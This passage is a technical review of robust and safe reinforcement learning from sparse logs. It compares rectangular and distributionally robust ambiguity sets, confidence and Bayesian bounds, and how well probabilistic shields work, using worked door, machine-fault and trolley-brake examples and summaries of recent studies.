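Grand-Clément gives a proof based on the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to the start. He builds a model with one state for each point and no actions to choose. In every plausible model, transitions follow the network's links, and the probabilities of moving into each point add up to 1. Because of this second condition, the transition probabilities from different states can't be chosen independently.

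The agent earns a reward only at the starting point, so the adversary tries to delay the agent's return as long as possible. The reward reaches its lowest conceivable value only if every trip visits all the other points before returning. A program that could always find the worst model could therefore also solve the puzzle.

With a rectangular set, the adversary's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the action in each state is a choice of distribution, so the usual backward calculation solves it.

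### Randomised choices

The kind of rectangularity can determine whether a state is feasible. Suppose there are 20 doors and exactly one leads to a ledge. If the robot picks a door at random, its risk is 5% under every plausible model, so the state is feasible at a tolerance of 5%. An (s,a)-rectangular set that lets each door be unsafe separately must include the model in which all 20 are unsafe, so the worst-case risk is 100% and the state is infeasible.

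Under an s-rectangular set, the best policy may have to randomise like this. Under an (s,a)-rectangular set, some deterministic policy is always optimal, because the adversary can respond to each action separately, so randomising doesn't help. Grand-Clément notes that random choices may be hard to explain to practitioners, for instance when the actions are medical treatments. Each door on its own also still has a worst-case risk of 100%, so a shield that tests doors one at a time would block all of them.

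Ho and colleagues study s-rectangular sets that limit the total deviation from the estimates across all actions in a state. Suppose two actions each have an estimated violation rate of 3%, and their true rates can exceed these estimates by a combined total of 4 percentage points. Always taking the same action has a worst case of 7%. Taking each action half the time has a worst case of 5%, because only half of the 4-point excess counts towards the overall rate. If each action's rate could separately exceed its estimate by 4 points, the worst case would be 7% for every policy.

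Ho and colleagues find that such sets typically lead to better policies when the learner estimates them from data. For several common ways of measuring the deviations, their algorithms often take only a logarithmic factor longer than solving an ordinary Markov decision process.

### The price of rectangularity

Both kinds of rectangularity discard links between states, which can make the computed risk much too high. Suppose a machine has a hidden fault that affects either stage one or stage two of its task, but never both. The affected stage fails 30% of the time and the other always works, so the true risk is 30% whichever stage has the fault.

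The recursion first computes a risk of 30% for stage two. At stage one it assumes the fault is there too, so the total risk is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%. No plausible model has this risk, because the fault would have to be in both stages. With ten stages and one fault, the true worst case would still be 30%, but the recursion would give 97%.

Grand-Clément explains that the recursion uses only what is plausible in each state, so it computes the answer for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the original one. By monotonicity, this can cause false-unsafe verdicts but no false-safe ones. He also proves that the recursion gives the right answer for every reward, starting state and discount factor only if the ambiguity set is s-rectangular once all mixtures of its models are added.

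Ignoring a link between states makes the result too pessimistic only when the worst case in one state rules out the worst case in another, as with the fault. The recursion also ignores that A has the same unknown violation rate at both stations, but this doesn't change the result, because the worst rate is 3.6% at either station and the adversary would choose it for both anyway.

The 51% is right, however, if the fault can move between stages during a run, because it may then strike at stage one and, if the machine gets through, again at stage two. Grand-Clément shows that if the probabilities can change at every step in response to the current state and action, the result is the same as for an (s,a)-rectangular set. Whether rectangularity is too cautious therefore depends on whether the unknown quantity stays fixed, which sparse logs may not show.

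One remedy is to add a flag to the state that records whether the adversary has already used the fault. The adversary can then use it at stage one or stage two, but not both, and the recursion gives 30%. Grand-Clément covers a related kind of ambiguity set under the name "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice".

The flag has to be used with care when the agent can choose its actions. Suppose stage two has a detour. A planner that can see the flag would take the detour only if the fault was still to come, but a real agent doesn't know where the fault is. The computed risk would be too low, for the same reason as in the two-door test when the model was chosen first.

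### Separate worst cases for reward and safety

A system usually also has a task to complete, so it must earn as much reward as it can while staying within its safety limit. In a robust constrained problem, reward and safety are both measured in the worst case, but the model that is worst for reward may not be worst for safety.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states, which can be read as a machine that earns 1 per step while working and must spend a certain amount of time in maintenance. At each working step the machine can request maintenance. The request succeeds with an unknown probability between 25% and 75%, and maintenance lasts one step. A probability of 75% is the worst case for earnings, because the machine is idle more often, and 25% is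 the worst case for meeting the maintenance requirement.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and the discounted total of maintenance steps must be at least 0.1. To guarantee this, the machine must request maintenance in 42% of its working steps. A planner that found the worst model for earnings and checked maintenance only in that model would choose a policy that requests it in only 14%. If requests succeeded only 25% of the time, the maintenance total would be 0.034, about a third of the requirement. The planner would have approved an unsafe policy even though the true model was in its ambiguity set.

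The difference between the worst cases also undermines a standard method for solving constrained problems, which replaces the limit with a penalty for breaking it and adjusts the penalty until the best policy complies. In ordinary constrained problems, this gives the same optimal value as the original problem, a property called strong duality. In the maintenance example, the method gives a guaranteed reward of 1.755, but a policy that decides afresh at each step can guarantee at most 1.727.

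Tossing a weighted coin once before each run could achieve the higher figure, with the machine requesting maintenance at every step in 45% of runs and never in the other 55%. This would meet the requirement on average but leave more than half of all runs without maintenance. The gap is small here, and Ma and colleagues note that methods based on Lagrange multipliers may still find the right policy.

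Their alternative improves the constraint whenever its worst-case violation exceeds a set margin, and otherwise improves the reward. The guaranteed bounds on lost reward and constraint violation both include a term that grows with the width of the ambiguity set. When sparse data leave that set wide, the final policy may exceed the limit by more. The original submission omitted this dependence on width, and a discussion during public review uncovered the error.

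The algorithm was tested on a 4-by-6 grid with a short route to the target and a longer one that stayed safe even on slippery ground. The training environment had no slipping. The robust algorithm learned the longer route, while a similar algorithm without the ambiguity set took the short one. Both could collect new experience during training, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with fixed logs.

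## How does the choice of ambiguity set change the verdict?

Actions A, B and C each have only two outcomes, so a range of violation rates was enough to describe the plausible models. An action with a hundred possible next states needs a rule for deciding which distributions over those states are plausible.

Distributionally robust optimization is the field that studies such rules. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe its central problem as

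min over decisions x of max over Q in K of E_Q[loss(x, Z)]

where Z is the uncertain outcome and K is the ambiguity set. This is maxmin expected utility with losses instead of utilities. Most often, K contains every distribution within a stated distance, called the radius, of the observed frequencies. If a violation counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, the inner maximum is the highest violation rate in K.

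### Distances from the observed frequencies

Let P̂(i) be the observed frequency of outcome *i* and Q(i) its probability in a candidate model. All 10 rows for B are safe, so P̂ is 1 for a safe outcome and 0 for a failure. The table shows the highest failure probability *q* that each distance allows for B at radius *r*.

| Distance | Formula | Highest q for B | At r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(Q‖P̂) | Σ Q(i) ln(Q(i)/P̂(i)) | 0 | 0% |
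| Pearson chi-squared | Σ (Q(i) − P̂(i))²/P̂(i) | 0 | 0% |
| KL(P̂‖Q) | Σ P̂(i) ln(P̂(i)/Q(i)) | 1 − e⁻ʳ | 25.9% |
| Neyman chi-squared | Σ (Q(i) − P̂(i))²/Q(i) | r/(1 + r) | 23.1% |
| Total variation | ½ Σ \|Q(i) − P̂(i)\| | r | 30% |

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. With Q first, the term for a failure is q·ln(q/0), which is infinite for any q above zero. The set therefore excludes every model in which B can fail, so B passes at any radius. The Pearson distance has the same effect because it divides by the observed frequency, which is zero here.

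With P̂ as the first argument, the failure term disappears, leaving a distance of −ln(1 − *q*). At a radius of ln(20)/10, or about 0.3, the highest *q* is 1 − 20^(−1/10), or 25.9%, which equals the binomial bound. The two agree because the probability of 10 clean rows is (1 − *q*)¹⁰, whose logarithm is −10 times the distance. Kuhn and colleagues call this a likelihood ambiguity set because it contains every distribution that gives the logged data at least a chosen likelihood.

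The order hardly matters for A. At a radius of ln(20)/400, the highest violation rate is 3.9% with Q first and 4.2% with P̂ first. Comparing the two sets only on well-logged actions would therefore show almost no difference.

The names are not much help either, because papers use them differently. In *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, Love and Bayraksan use "χ²-distance" for what Kuhn and colleagues call Neyman and "modified χ²-distance" for what they call Pearson. Love and Bayraksan also note that several earlier papers use "Kullback-Leibler" for the reversed order. For total variation, Kuhn and colleagues report that most of the literature uses a set restricted to outcomes that have already occurred. With that restriction, B passes at any radius here too.

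### Which sets can include an unseen failure

All five distances in the table are φ-divergences, meaning that they have the form

Σ P̂(i) · φ(Q(i)/P̂(i))

for some convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. An outcome with an observed frequency of zero contributes Q(i) times the limit of φ(t)/t as *t* grows. If φ grows faster than a straight line, that limit is infinite and the set excludes the outcome. If φ grows no faster than a straight line, the outcome can have some probability. Love and Bayraksan call this "popping" a scenario. They call the opposite "suppressing", when a plausible model gives zero probability to an outcome that did occur, which is possible if φ(0) is finite.

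| | Can suppress observed outcomes | Cannot suppress them |
|---|---|---|
| Can pop unseen outcomes | Total variation, Hellinger | KL(P̂‖Q), Neyman chi-squared |
| Cannot pop them | KL(Q‖P̂), Pearson chi-squared | J-divergence (both KL orders added together) |

Among outcomes that have zero probability under the nominal model, the worst-case model can provably give positive probability only to the worst one. This suits a safety judgment, where the worst outcome is the violation, but only if someone has included the violation in the list of possible outcomes.

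In one example, a planner decides how much generating capacity to build under six scenarios of demand and equipment availability. The costliest scenario never occurred, and the other five occurred once each. With KL(P̂‖Q) at a nominal 95% confidence, the worst-case model assigned the unseen scenario a probability of 63%, whereas with KL(Q‖P̂) that probability would have been zero.

Love and Bayraksan advise against popping when the scenarios come only from observation and the planner has little theoretical understanding of the problem. This advice may be reasonable for planning average costs, but following it for B would guarantee a pass. They recommend popping when experts have added scenarios of interest to the observed ones. A safety limit is such a case, because whoever set it believed that a violation could happen.

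### Near misses

*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) lists the exclusion of unseen outcomes as a well-known shortcoming of φ-divergences such as KL(Q‖P̂). The Wasserstein distance avoids it by taking into account how far apart the outcomes are. Kuhn and colleagues compare two distributions to piles of sand. In its simplest form, the distance is the least total work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times how far it moves:

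W(Q, P̂) = min over transport plans of Σ (probability moved from i to j) × (distance from i to j)

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, developed this approach for decisions based on a finite set of samples. If a safe outcome and a failure are a distance *d* apart, moving probability *q* from one to the other shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of q·d. The highest failure probability for B within radius *r* is therefore r/d, capped at 100%.

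The set can take into account how far each run stopped from the line, which a column of "safe" and "failed" doesn't record. Suppose all 10 of B's runs stopped 4 m short of the line and the radius is 0.1 m. The worst violation rate is 0.1/4, or 2.5%, and B passes. If they had all stopped 0.5 m short, the worst rate would be 20% and B would fail, although there are no violations in either case.

Whether a distance-based ambiguity set helps depends on how failures happen. If a worn brake makes trolleys stop a little later each time, a run that stops well short of the line is good evidence of safety. If a brake either works or fails completely, the next trolley may go straight over the line even if the last ten stopped well short. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a radius of zero leaves only the observed frequencies in the set. A radius as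 large as the greatest distance between outcomes also admits distributions in which any single outcome, including a violation, is certain.

Moment sets limit only summary statistics such as the mean and variance. Herbert Scarf used one in 1958 to work out how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calls a set with a fixed mean and covariance a Chebyshev set, and a set with only a fixed mean a Markov set.

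Suppose B's runs stopped 4 m short of the line on average, with a standard deviation of 1 m. The highest chance of crossing the line under any distribution with those figures is 1²/(1² + 4²), or 5.9%, so B fails. It would still fail after a million clean rows with the same mean and standard deviation, because the set depends only on those two figures. With 10 rows, the set can also be too small, because the estimates may be wrong. If the true standard deviation were 2 m, the worst case would be 20%. If the table records only 0 for safe and 1 for failed, fixing the mean at its observed value of zero rules out failure.

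### How large the set should be

Even a set that allows unseen failures can produce a false-safe verdict if its radius is too small. The simplest choice is a single radius for every action. With KL(P̂‖Q), this reverses the verdicts on A and B:

| Radius | Worst rate for A | Worst rate for B | Verdicts at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 for both | 9.9% | 4.9% | A fails, B passes |
| ln(20)/n, where n is the number of rows | 4.2% | 25.9% | A passes, B fails |

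A fixed radius does not depend on sample size, so B's bound would be 4.9% whether it had one clean row or a million. The bound therefore makes no allowance for the chance that an action with few rows has a clean record by luck. An action with a violation rate just above 4.9% has a 61% chance of producing 10 clean rows, so for B the bound provides very little protection. For A, the same radius corresponds to an error probability of at most one in 485 million, which is far stricter than required.

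A radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/n keeps the error probability the same for both actions. Kuhn and colleagues cite a proof by Henry Lam that, with enough data, a likelihood set with this radius gives the least conservative bound possible at a given confidence. The estimated safe set is still too small where coverage is poor, as it is with the binomial bound.

Many papers set the radius with a formula that Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues proposed in 2013. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives it as

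r = φ″(1) · χ²/(2n)

where φ″(1) is the curvature of φ at 1 and χ² is a percentile of the chi-squared distribution. For two outcomes and 95% confidence, χ² is 3.84. The four distances to which the formula applies then give these worst rates:

| Distance | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| KL(Q‖P̂) | 3.5% | 0% |
| Pearson chi-squared | 3.4% | 0% |
| KL(P̂‖Q) | 3.7% | 17.5% |
| Neyman chi-squared | 3.9% | 27.8% |

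All four sets have nominal 95% confidence. They agree closely on A, but for B they range from certain safety to a violation rate above one in four. The formula is a large-sample approximation, and 10 rows are too few for it. Even the 17.5% is too low, because an action with that violation rate would produce 10 clean rows about 15% of the time, more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

More clean rows do not cure this. Under KL(P̂‖Q), the formula passes an action after 38 clean rows, compared with 59 for the binomial bound. The approximation becomes accurate only when the logs contain a fair number of violations, which is unlikely for a rare accident. Love and Bayraksan mention corrections for small samples, but for a violation rate it is easier to use the binomial bound directly. (For total variation the formula does not apply at all, because its φ has a kink at 1.)

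### Actions with no rows

C has no observed frequencies to measure a distance from, so any bound below 100% has to come from an assumption.

One possible assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar actions have similar violation rates. Suppose C is the same manoeuvre as A with the steering wheel turned one degree further, and an engineer believes that the violation rate changes by at most one percentage point per degree. A's bound is 3.6%, so C's is 4.6% and C passes. At two degrees, C's bound would be 5.6% and it would fail. The engineer cannot justify the one-point figure from the logs unless they contain other pairs of nearby actions, and even then it may not hold around C, because tyres can grip at one steering angle and skid at the next.

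A known graph could rule out a violation after C entirely, whatever the logs contain. A prior can also bound C's violation rate, even if C has never been used. Under the uniform prior, the rate has a 95% chance of being below 95%, which is too loose a bound to be much use. Adding prior evidence worth 50 clean rows, perhaps from experience with similar brakes, would lower the bound to 5.7%.

### Bayesian sets

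Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, build ambiguity sets from priors and compare them with the usual kind. A common confidence-based set limits the total difference between the true and estimated next-state probabilities:

Σ |Q(i) − P̂(i)| ≤ √( (2/n) · ln(S · A · 2^S / δ) )

The Bayesian alternative draws many models from the posterior and centres the ambiguity set on their average. It makes the radius just large enough for the set to contain all but a fraction δ/(S·A) of the draws, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and δ the permitted chance of error.

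For B alone, a Bayesian set of this kind with a uniform prior and δ at 5% extends to a violation rate of 23.8%. With the Jeffreys prior, the top 5% of the posterior starts at 17.1%. B fails under both priors, though under the Jeffreys prior it would have passed if judged by its average rate of 4.5%. With the prior worth 50 extra clean rows, the bound drops to 4.8% and B passes. That pass would be a false-safe verdict if the 50 rows came from a better brake. *DRO with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets* (2024) warns that an overly concentrated prior combined with few observations is likely to lead to overly optimistic decisions.

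The two kinds of set also have different guarantees. Gupta (2015), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explains the difference with a manager who stocks many products. The confidence-based guarantee applies across products that have the same true demand but whose sales records differ by chance, while the Bayesian guarantee applies across products that have the same sales record but different true demands.

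The Bayesian version seems closer to what matters about B, which is how often actions with 10 clean rows turn out to be dangerous. It also remains valid when the learner picks the action with the cleanest record, since it already conditions on that record. But it is correct only if the prior matches how violation rates actually vary between actions, and sparse logs are poor evidence of that.

### Ensembles of learned models

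When states are camera images or dozens of sensor readings, no one can list every possible next state. Many methods therefore train several neural networks on the same logs and treat this ensemble as the ambiguity set. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, with networks that each predict a distribution over next states and rewards. At every backup, their method uses the network that gives the lowest value. They expect the networks to extrapolate differently where data are scarce, which would widen the set there without anyone choosing a radius.

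If the networks were independent draws from a correct posterior, even a small ensemble would be useful. An action's true violation rate would exceed all five networks' predictions only one time in six, and with 19 networks that would fall to 5%. With a uniform prior and 10 rows with no violations, there would be a 1.5% chance that all five networks put B's violation rate at or below 5%.

Ordinary training does not produce such draws. Each network in the method of Lin and colleagues maximises the likelihood of the logged data, and for 10 clean rows that likelihood is highest at a violation rate of zero. If all the networks fit B's rows closely, they all predict that B is safe, which is also the verdict from a set based on KL(Q‖P̂). Training each network on a different random resample of the rows would not help, since a resample of 10 clean rows is also clean. For C, the data don't determine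 whether the networks' predictions agree, so their spread depends on how the networks are initialised and what they generalise from. In robotics, too, all the networks in an ensemble can make the same wrong prediction with high confidence.

Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble revealed missing data in a test by Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. They logged only one of two actions, which gave a reward half the time, and trained the ensemble to predict the rewards. The networks disagreed about 10 times as much on the unlogged action as on the logged one.

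Ni and colleagues use this disagreement in the opposite way from Lin and colleagues. They treat the ensemble as a rough posterior and maximise the average reward over it, using a policy that can learn as it acts. In the test, their agent briefly tried the unlogged action and kept it only if it gave a higher reward. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty never tried it. The averaging agent lost slightly when the unlogged action was worse, but did much better than the penalised agent when it was better.

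Across 33 benchmark datasets, the full method performed about as well as leading conservative methods, so earning rewards from sparse logs does not always require worst-case judgment. But when there is a safety limit, trying C even once to see what happens may violate it.

### Does the set need to contain the whole true model?

The proof that a robust safe set lies inside the true one assumes that the ambiguity set contains the true model. Petrik and Russell object that this condition is stronger than a good decision requires. A robust backup uses the next-state distribution only to compute the expected value of the next state, so the worst-case expected value over the set only has to be at least as bad as the true one. This can hold even if the true distribution lies outside the set.

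The difference is large when an action has many next states. Suppose A has 100 possible next states, one of which is a violation, and the learner needs a bound only for this action. The term inside the logarithm in their confidence-based formula is then 2¹⁰⁰/0.05. With 400 rows the radius is 0.60, which allows a violation rate as high as 32%, 30 percentage points above the observed 2%. If the learner first merges the 99 safe states into one, the same formula gives an upper limit of 9.4%. The binomial bound for A is 3.6%.

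Their method, RSVF, exploits this gap. It starts from a rough guess of the values, makes the sets just large enough to be safe for that guess, and solves the robust problem with those sets. If the sets are not safe for the new solution's values, it adjusts them to cover those too and solves the problem again. The loop may not end, in which case RSVF can fall back on the larger Bayesian sets.

One test compared the sets on a single action that could lead to any of five states with fixed values, using 200 simulated datasets for each sample size. A method with 95% confidence should overestimate the true value in about 5% of cases. RSVF did so in about 5%, but the confidence-based and Bayesian sets never overestimated it, so they were larger than necessary. On two longer tasks, even RSVF never overestimated the value.

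These tests provide little evidence about thin coverage, because every state in the longer tasks had the same number of samples. Petrik and Russell also assumed that any transition missing from the data was impossible, to make the confidence-based sets less conservative. Under that assumption, B would pass at any radius.

Gupta supports the objection by proving that, with enough data, confidence-based sets are larger than necessary by a factor that grows at least as fast as √*d*, where *d* is how many numbers describe the unknown distribution. His smaller sets satisfy the Bayesian guarantee for any constraint that is concave in the unknown probabilities, as a single action's violation rate is. But he also proves that, for at least one convex constraint, any set with the guarantee must be about as large as the confidence-based ones. The risk of a whole run multiplies unknown probabilities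 together, so it need not be concave.

The larger set does have the advantage of protecting against the optimizer's curse without a prior. After a search for the safest-looking plan, a set fitted to one value function is safe only if something else accounts for the search. In RSVF, the prior does this.

In *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) conclude that excessive caution comes from assuming very little about the distribution, not from the worst-case approach. They study data that may be partly corrupted and prove that a set combining the Kullback-Leibler and total variation distances is the smallest possible at a given confidence. When they also assume that the true distribution belongs to a known family, the set is never larger than one based on a classical optimal estimator.

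The objection makes no difference for B. B has only two outcomes, so its whole model is a single number, the violation rate the learner needs. A smaller ambiguity set would require more rows or a stronger assumption about B.

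## What happens to computed safe sets as the data shrink?

With fewer rows, a learner that uses raw frequencies accepts more unsafe actions, while one that uses an upper confidence bound rejects more safe ones. Suppose the tolerated violation rate is 5%, a safe action has a rate of 2%, and an unsafe action has a rate of 10%. The table shows how often each rule misclassifies these actions, with the bound at 95% confidence.

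| Rows per action | Frequency accepts the unsafe action | Frequency rejects the safe action | Bound accepts the unsafe action | Bound rejects the safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 6% |
| 100 | 6% | 2% | under 0.1% | 60% |
| 30 | 18% | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 35% | 18% | 0% | 100% |

Raw frequencies can make a single action look either safer or less safe than it is. When there are several unsafe actions, the optimizer's curse makes it more likely that at least one will be wrongly judged safe. With five unsafe actions and 10 rows of data for each, this would happen 88% of the time.

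Two 2026 studies tested how the amount of data affects whole runs. Both built shields from datasets of different sizes and let a learner choose among the actions the shield allowed.

### The same number of samples for every action

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields. One used the true transition probabilities, and another used estimates from sample frequencies. The other two used robust models with Clopper-Pearson intervals, at 95% confidence for the whole model. One of these was given a list of the possible transitions, while the other used an assumed minimum transition probability. A simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state.

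| Task | States in the shield's model | Safety requirement | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | 1,040 | Use the fast setting at most 50 times | 50% |
| Media Streaming, alternative | 2,222 | Keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 50% |
| Colour Bomb | 225 | Never enter a bomb cell | 50% |
| Colour Bomb, second rule | 4,950 | After a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay for one more | 99% |
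| Pacman | 4,624 | Never meet the ghost | 95% |
| Pacman Slippery | 4,624 | Never meet the ghost | 50% |

The models leave out details that don't affect safety. Pacman's coins can form up to 2²⁸ patterns, for example, but only the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost matter for a collision.

At small and moderate sample sizes, the point-estimate shield often missed the required safety level, even though it often earned a high reward, as in Pacman. Every action had the same number of samples, so uneven coverage was not the cause. Poor choices by the learner were not the cause either, because a correct shield allows only policies that meet the requirement.

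Every robust shield that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could build met the safety requirement. With few samples, the shields were much safer than required but earned less reward. Their rewards approached those of the shield with the true probabilities as the number of samples grew. In Pacman Slippery, no robust shield existed for the smallest samples because no policy kept the worst-case risk within the allowed 50%. A shield based on the true probabilities did exist, so the estimated safe set had shrunk until it excluded a feasible starting state.

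The original Media Streaming task is less informative about sparse data. Its safety rule depends only on how often the agent picks the fast setting, so chance does not affect whether the agent breaks it. A point estimate should get this right after one sample of each action.

A robust shield needs many samples partly because all its intervals must hold at once. Colour Bomb has 225 states and five actions, which allows up to 253,125 transitions if nobody knows which ones are possible. Dividing the 5% chance of error among them raises the number of clean rows needed to establish a 5% limit from 72 to 315. If the possible transitions are known, there are at most 5,625 of them and the number of rows needed is 241.

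Logs rarely contain 241 rows for every action in every state. Even 10 samples per state-action pair would require 11,250 rows for Colour Bomb, including rows for actions that a careful operator would never take. The experiment isolates the effect of having less data, but it doesn't test what happens when some actions have plenty of rows and others have none.

The safety checks were also fairly coarse. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and a policy that breaks the rule in 10% of episodes has a 21% chance of completing all 15 without a violation. One evaluation cannot distinguish 90% safety from the 99% that the second Colour Bomb rule requires. Averaging over evaluations during training helps, but the study used only three random seeds. If one dataset in five produced an unsafe shield, three datasets would all produce safe shields about half the time.

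### Logs from a partly random policy

Galesloot and colleagues generated their logs with a behaviour policy that mixed a sensible rule with random actions, so some actions appeared in far more rows than others.

| Task | Goal | States | Tolerated risk | Random share of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | Reach a target without entering a trap | 50 | 20% | 50% |
| Wet Chicken | Paddle to the edge of a waterfall without going over | 26 | 20% | 95% |
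| Frozen Lake | Cross slippery ice without falling into a hole | 64 | 20% | 50% |
| Pacman | Cross a maze without meeting either of two ghosts | 117,649 | 1% | 50% |

They counted how often each action led to each next state and used Hoeffding's inequality to turn the counts into intervals on the transition probabilities, at 90% confidence for the whole model. The robust recursion then gave the lowest chance, consistent with those intervals, of reaching the target without first entering an unsafe state. The shield allowed an action if that chance exceeded 80%, or 99% in Pacman.

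Galesloot and colleagues added this shield to two existing offline learners, SPIBB and DUIPI. SPIBB follows the behaviour policy wherever the logs contain only a few rows for an action, and DUIPI lowers the estimated value of actions with uncertain outcomes. The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average reward across all runs and across the worst 10.

With small datasets, both learners earned more with the shield than without it. The gain was generally larger in the worst runs. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. With enough data, the shielded and unshielded learners performed about equally well.

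On Frozen Lake, the shielded learners' policies did very little when the datasets were small. They avoided the holes but hardly ever reached the goal, so the reward was just above zero. The unshielded learners didn't reach the goal either, and their policies included unsafe actions.

The width of the intervals probably explains the idleness. Each action on the 8-by-8 grid can lead to at most three squares, which gives up to 768 transitions. The formula gives each estimate a margin of ±69 percentage points after 10 rows per action, ±22 points after 100 and ±7 points after 1,000. With 10 rows, the worst-case chance of reaching the goal over a route of a dozen or more moves would be close to zero.

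In that situation no action passes, and the shield allows the ones closest to passing. But the safety theorem assumes that every state has an action that passes, so it almost certainly did not cover the idle policies, and it doesn't explain why they stayed out of the holes. The policies also failed the requirement as written, which was to reach the goal safely.

Galesloot and colleagues judged safety mainly from the reward. A negative average means that the policy sometimes enters unsafe states, but a policy with a positive average can enter them too. For example, if the goal were worth 1 and a hole −1, a policy that fell into a hole in 30% of runs and reached the goal in the rest would average 0.4. The results are therefore good evidence that the shield helps when data are scarce, but weaker evidence of how often it allowed unsafe actions.

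One result does suggest that the estimated safe set grew with the data. Galesloot and colleagues also ran the behaviour policy with the shield but without further learning. On some tasks, this policy did worse with more data, because the intervals narrowed and more of its risky actions passed the fixed threshold. Those actions could lower the reward even if they were within the tolerance.

The shield also relied on a list of unsafe states and a known graph, so action C can pass even when the data has no rows for it. If C passes only because the graph wrongly omits a transition to a hole, the intervals cannot reveal the mistake. With the correct graph, C would fail, because it would lead to the hole almost every time under the worst model.

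### Promised and actual performance

Badings, Abate and colleagues (2021) directly compared predicted and actual safety in *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*. They planned a drone's flight past obstacles to a goal in strong turbulence. The drone's motion was known apart from the turbulence, which they sampled between 25 and 12,800 times. They planned once with observed frequencies and once with intervals, then simulated each controller 10,000 times.

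The controllers planned from frequencies performed much worse than predicted, while those planned from intervals always performed at least as well as guaranteed. The interval method needed at least 3,200 samples to guarantee the required 75% chance of success. Since the drone and the weather were the same throughout, a good enough controller also existed at smaller sample sizes, so the method's failures to guarantee one there were false-unsafe verdicts.

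The stated confidence of 99% applied to each transition separately, and the models had between 9 and 24 million transitions. The theorem doesn't establish that all the intervals held at once, so the simulations are the stronger evidence. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) instead divides a 5% chance of error among all transitions. In a car-parking task with 10,000 samples, its Clopper-Pearson intervals gave better guarantees than an earlier formula from the same line of work, so changing the formula can enlarge the estimated safe set without new data.

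More data bring a point estimate closer to the truth but don't make it a guarantee. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) constructs a decision process in which, for every finite sample size, the value computed from frequencies has at least a 25% chance of being higher than what the resulting policy achieves.

Worst-case methods can also remain cautious when data are plentiful. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) compares two ways of computing the region a system might enter. The worst-case method allows for every model consistent with the data and a known limit on the noise. The other method uses half the data to adjust the region so that it covers a chosen share of runs. With 200 short runs, the worst-case region was on average 2.6 times as large, and adding data did not close the gap. A larger region is more likely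 to overlap an obstacle, so fewer starting states count as safe, but it covers every possible noise sequence, while the smaller region may miss a few.

### When the shield influences the data

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) let an agent collect its own data and periodically rebuilt the shield from that data. They again assumed a known graph. They used five simulated tasks, ran each setting 100 times, and recorded how often no action met the 5% tolerance.

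Before the agent had collected any data, the verdict depended entirely on the estimator. An optimistic shield, which judges each action by the best model in its interval, accepted almost everything. A robust shield usually rejected every action, and so did a shield built on a point estimate. Point estimates easily accept untested actions, but this one used smoothing, which starts by treating all possible next states as equally likely, so a single dangerous neighbour made an action look very risky.

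After one or two updates, most shields usually found an action that passed. The robust shield based on Hoeffding's inequality sometimes still found none, because it needs more data. The default robust shield used narrower intervals that adapt to the counts but have no guarantee for finite data.

How often the default shield was rebuilt also affected the final policies. The table shows three of the tasks: avoiding another aircraft, getting past a predator, and visiting checkpoints near a gravity well.

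| Episodes between updates | Unsafe runs, aircraft | Unsafe runs, predator | Unsafe runs, gravity well | Reward, gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | 9.7% | 0.0% | −2.32 |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 3.9% | 8.27 |
| 2,000 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 8.2% | 12.92 |

When shields are updated frequently, the first ones are built from less data. In the gravity well task, this produced safe policies that achieved almost nothing, much like those on Frozen Lake. In the other two tasks, frequent updates were associated with more unsafe runs, perhaps because early shields kept the agent on routes it would otherwise have abandoned.

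How far the shield looked ahead could matter even more. At the gravity well, 47.1% of runs were unsafe with a lookahead of six steps and 1.5% with 200. In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, it took the risky road and 40.1% of runs were unsafe, while no runs were unsafe with a lookahead of 100 or more.

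The aircraft task also shows that a robust shield can lead to a less safe policy than an optimistic one. The agent found a mediocre route early and used it often, so the intervals along it became narrow. A safer route had few visits, which left its intervals wide and made its worst case look worse. Because the shield rarely found an action that passed, it usually allowed only the actions with the best worst case, and this kept the agent on the familiar route. Wrongly judging the safer route unsafe therefore led to more violations.

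To counter this, Brorholt and colleagues had the agent ignore the shield and act at random in 5% of its steps. An agent that learns only from fixed logs can't do this, so a route that the behaviour policy used often may keep looking safer than a better one it rarely took.

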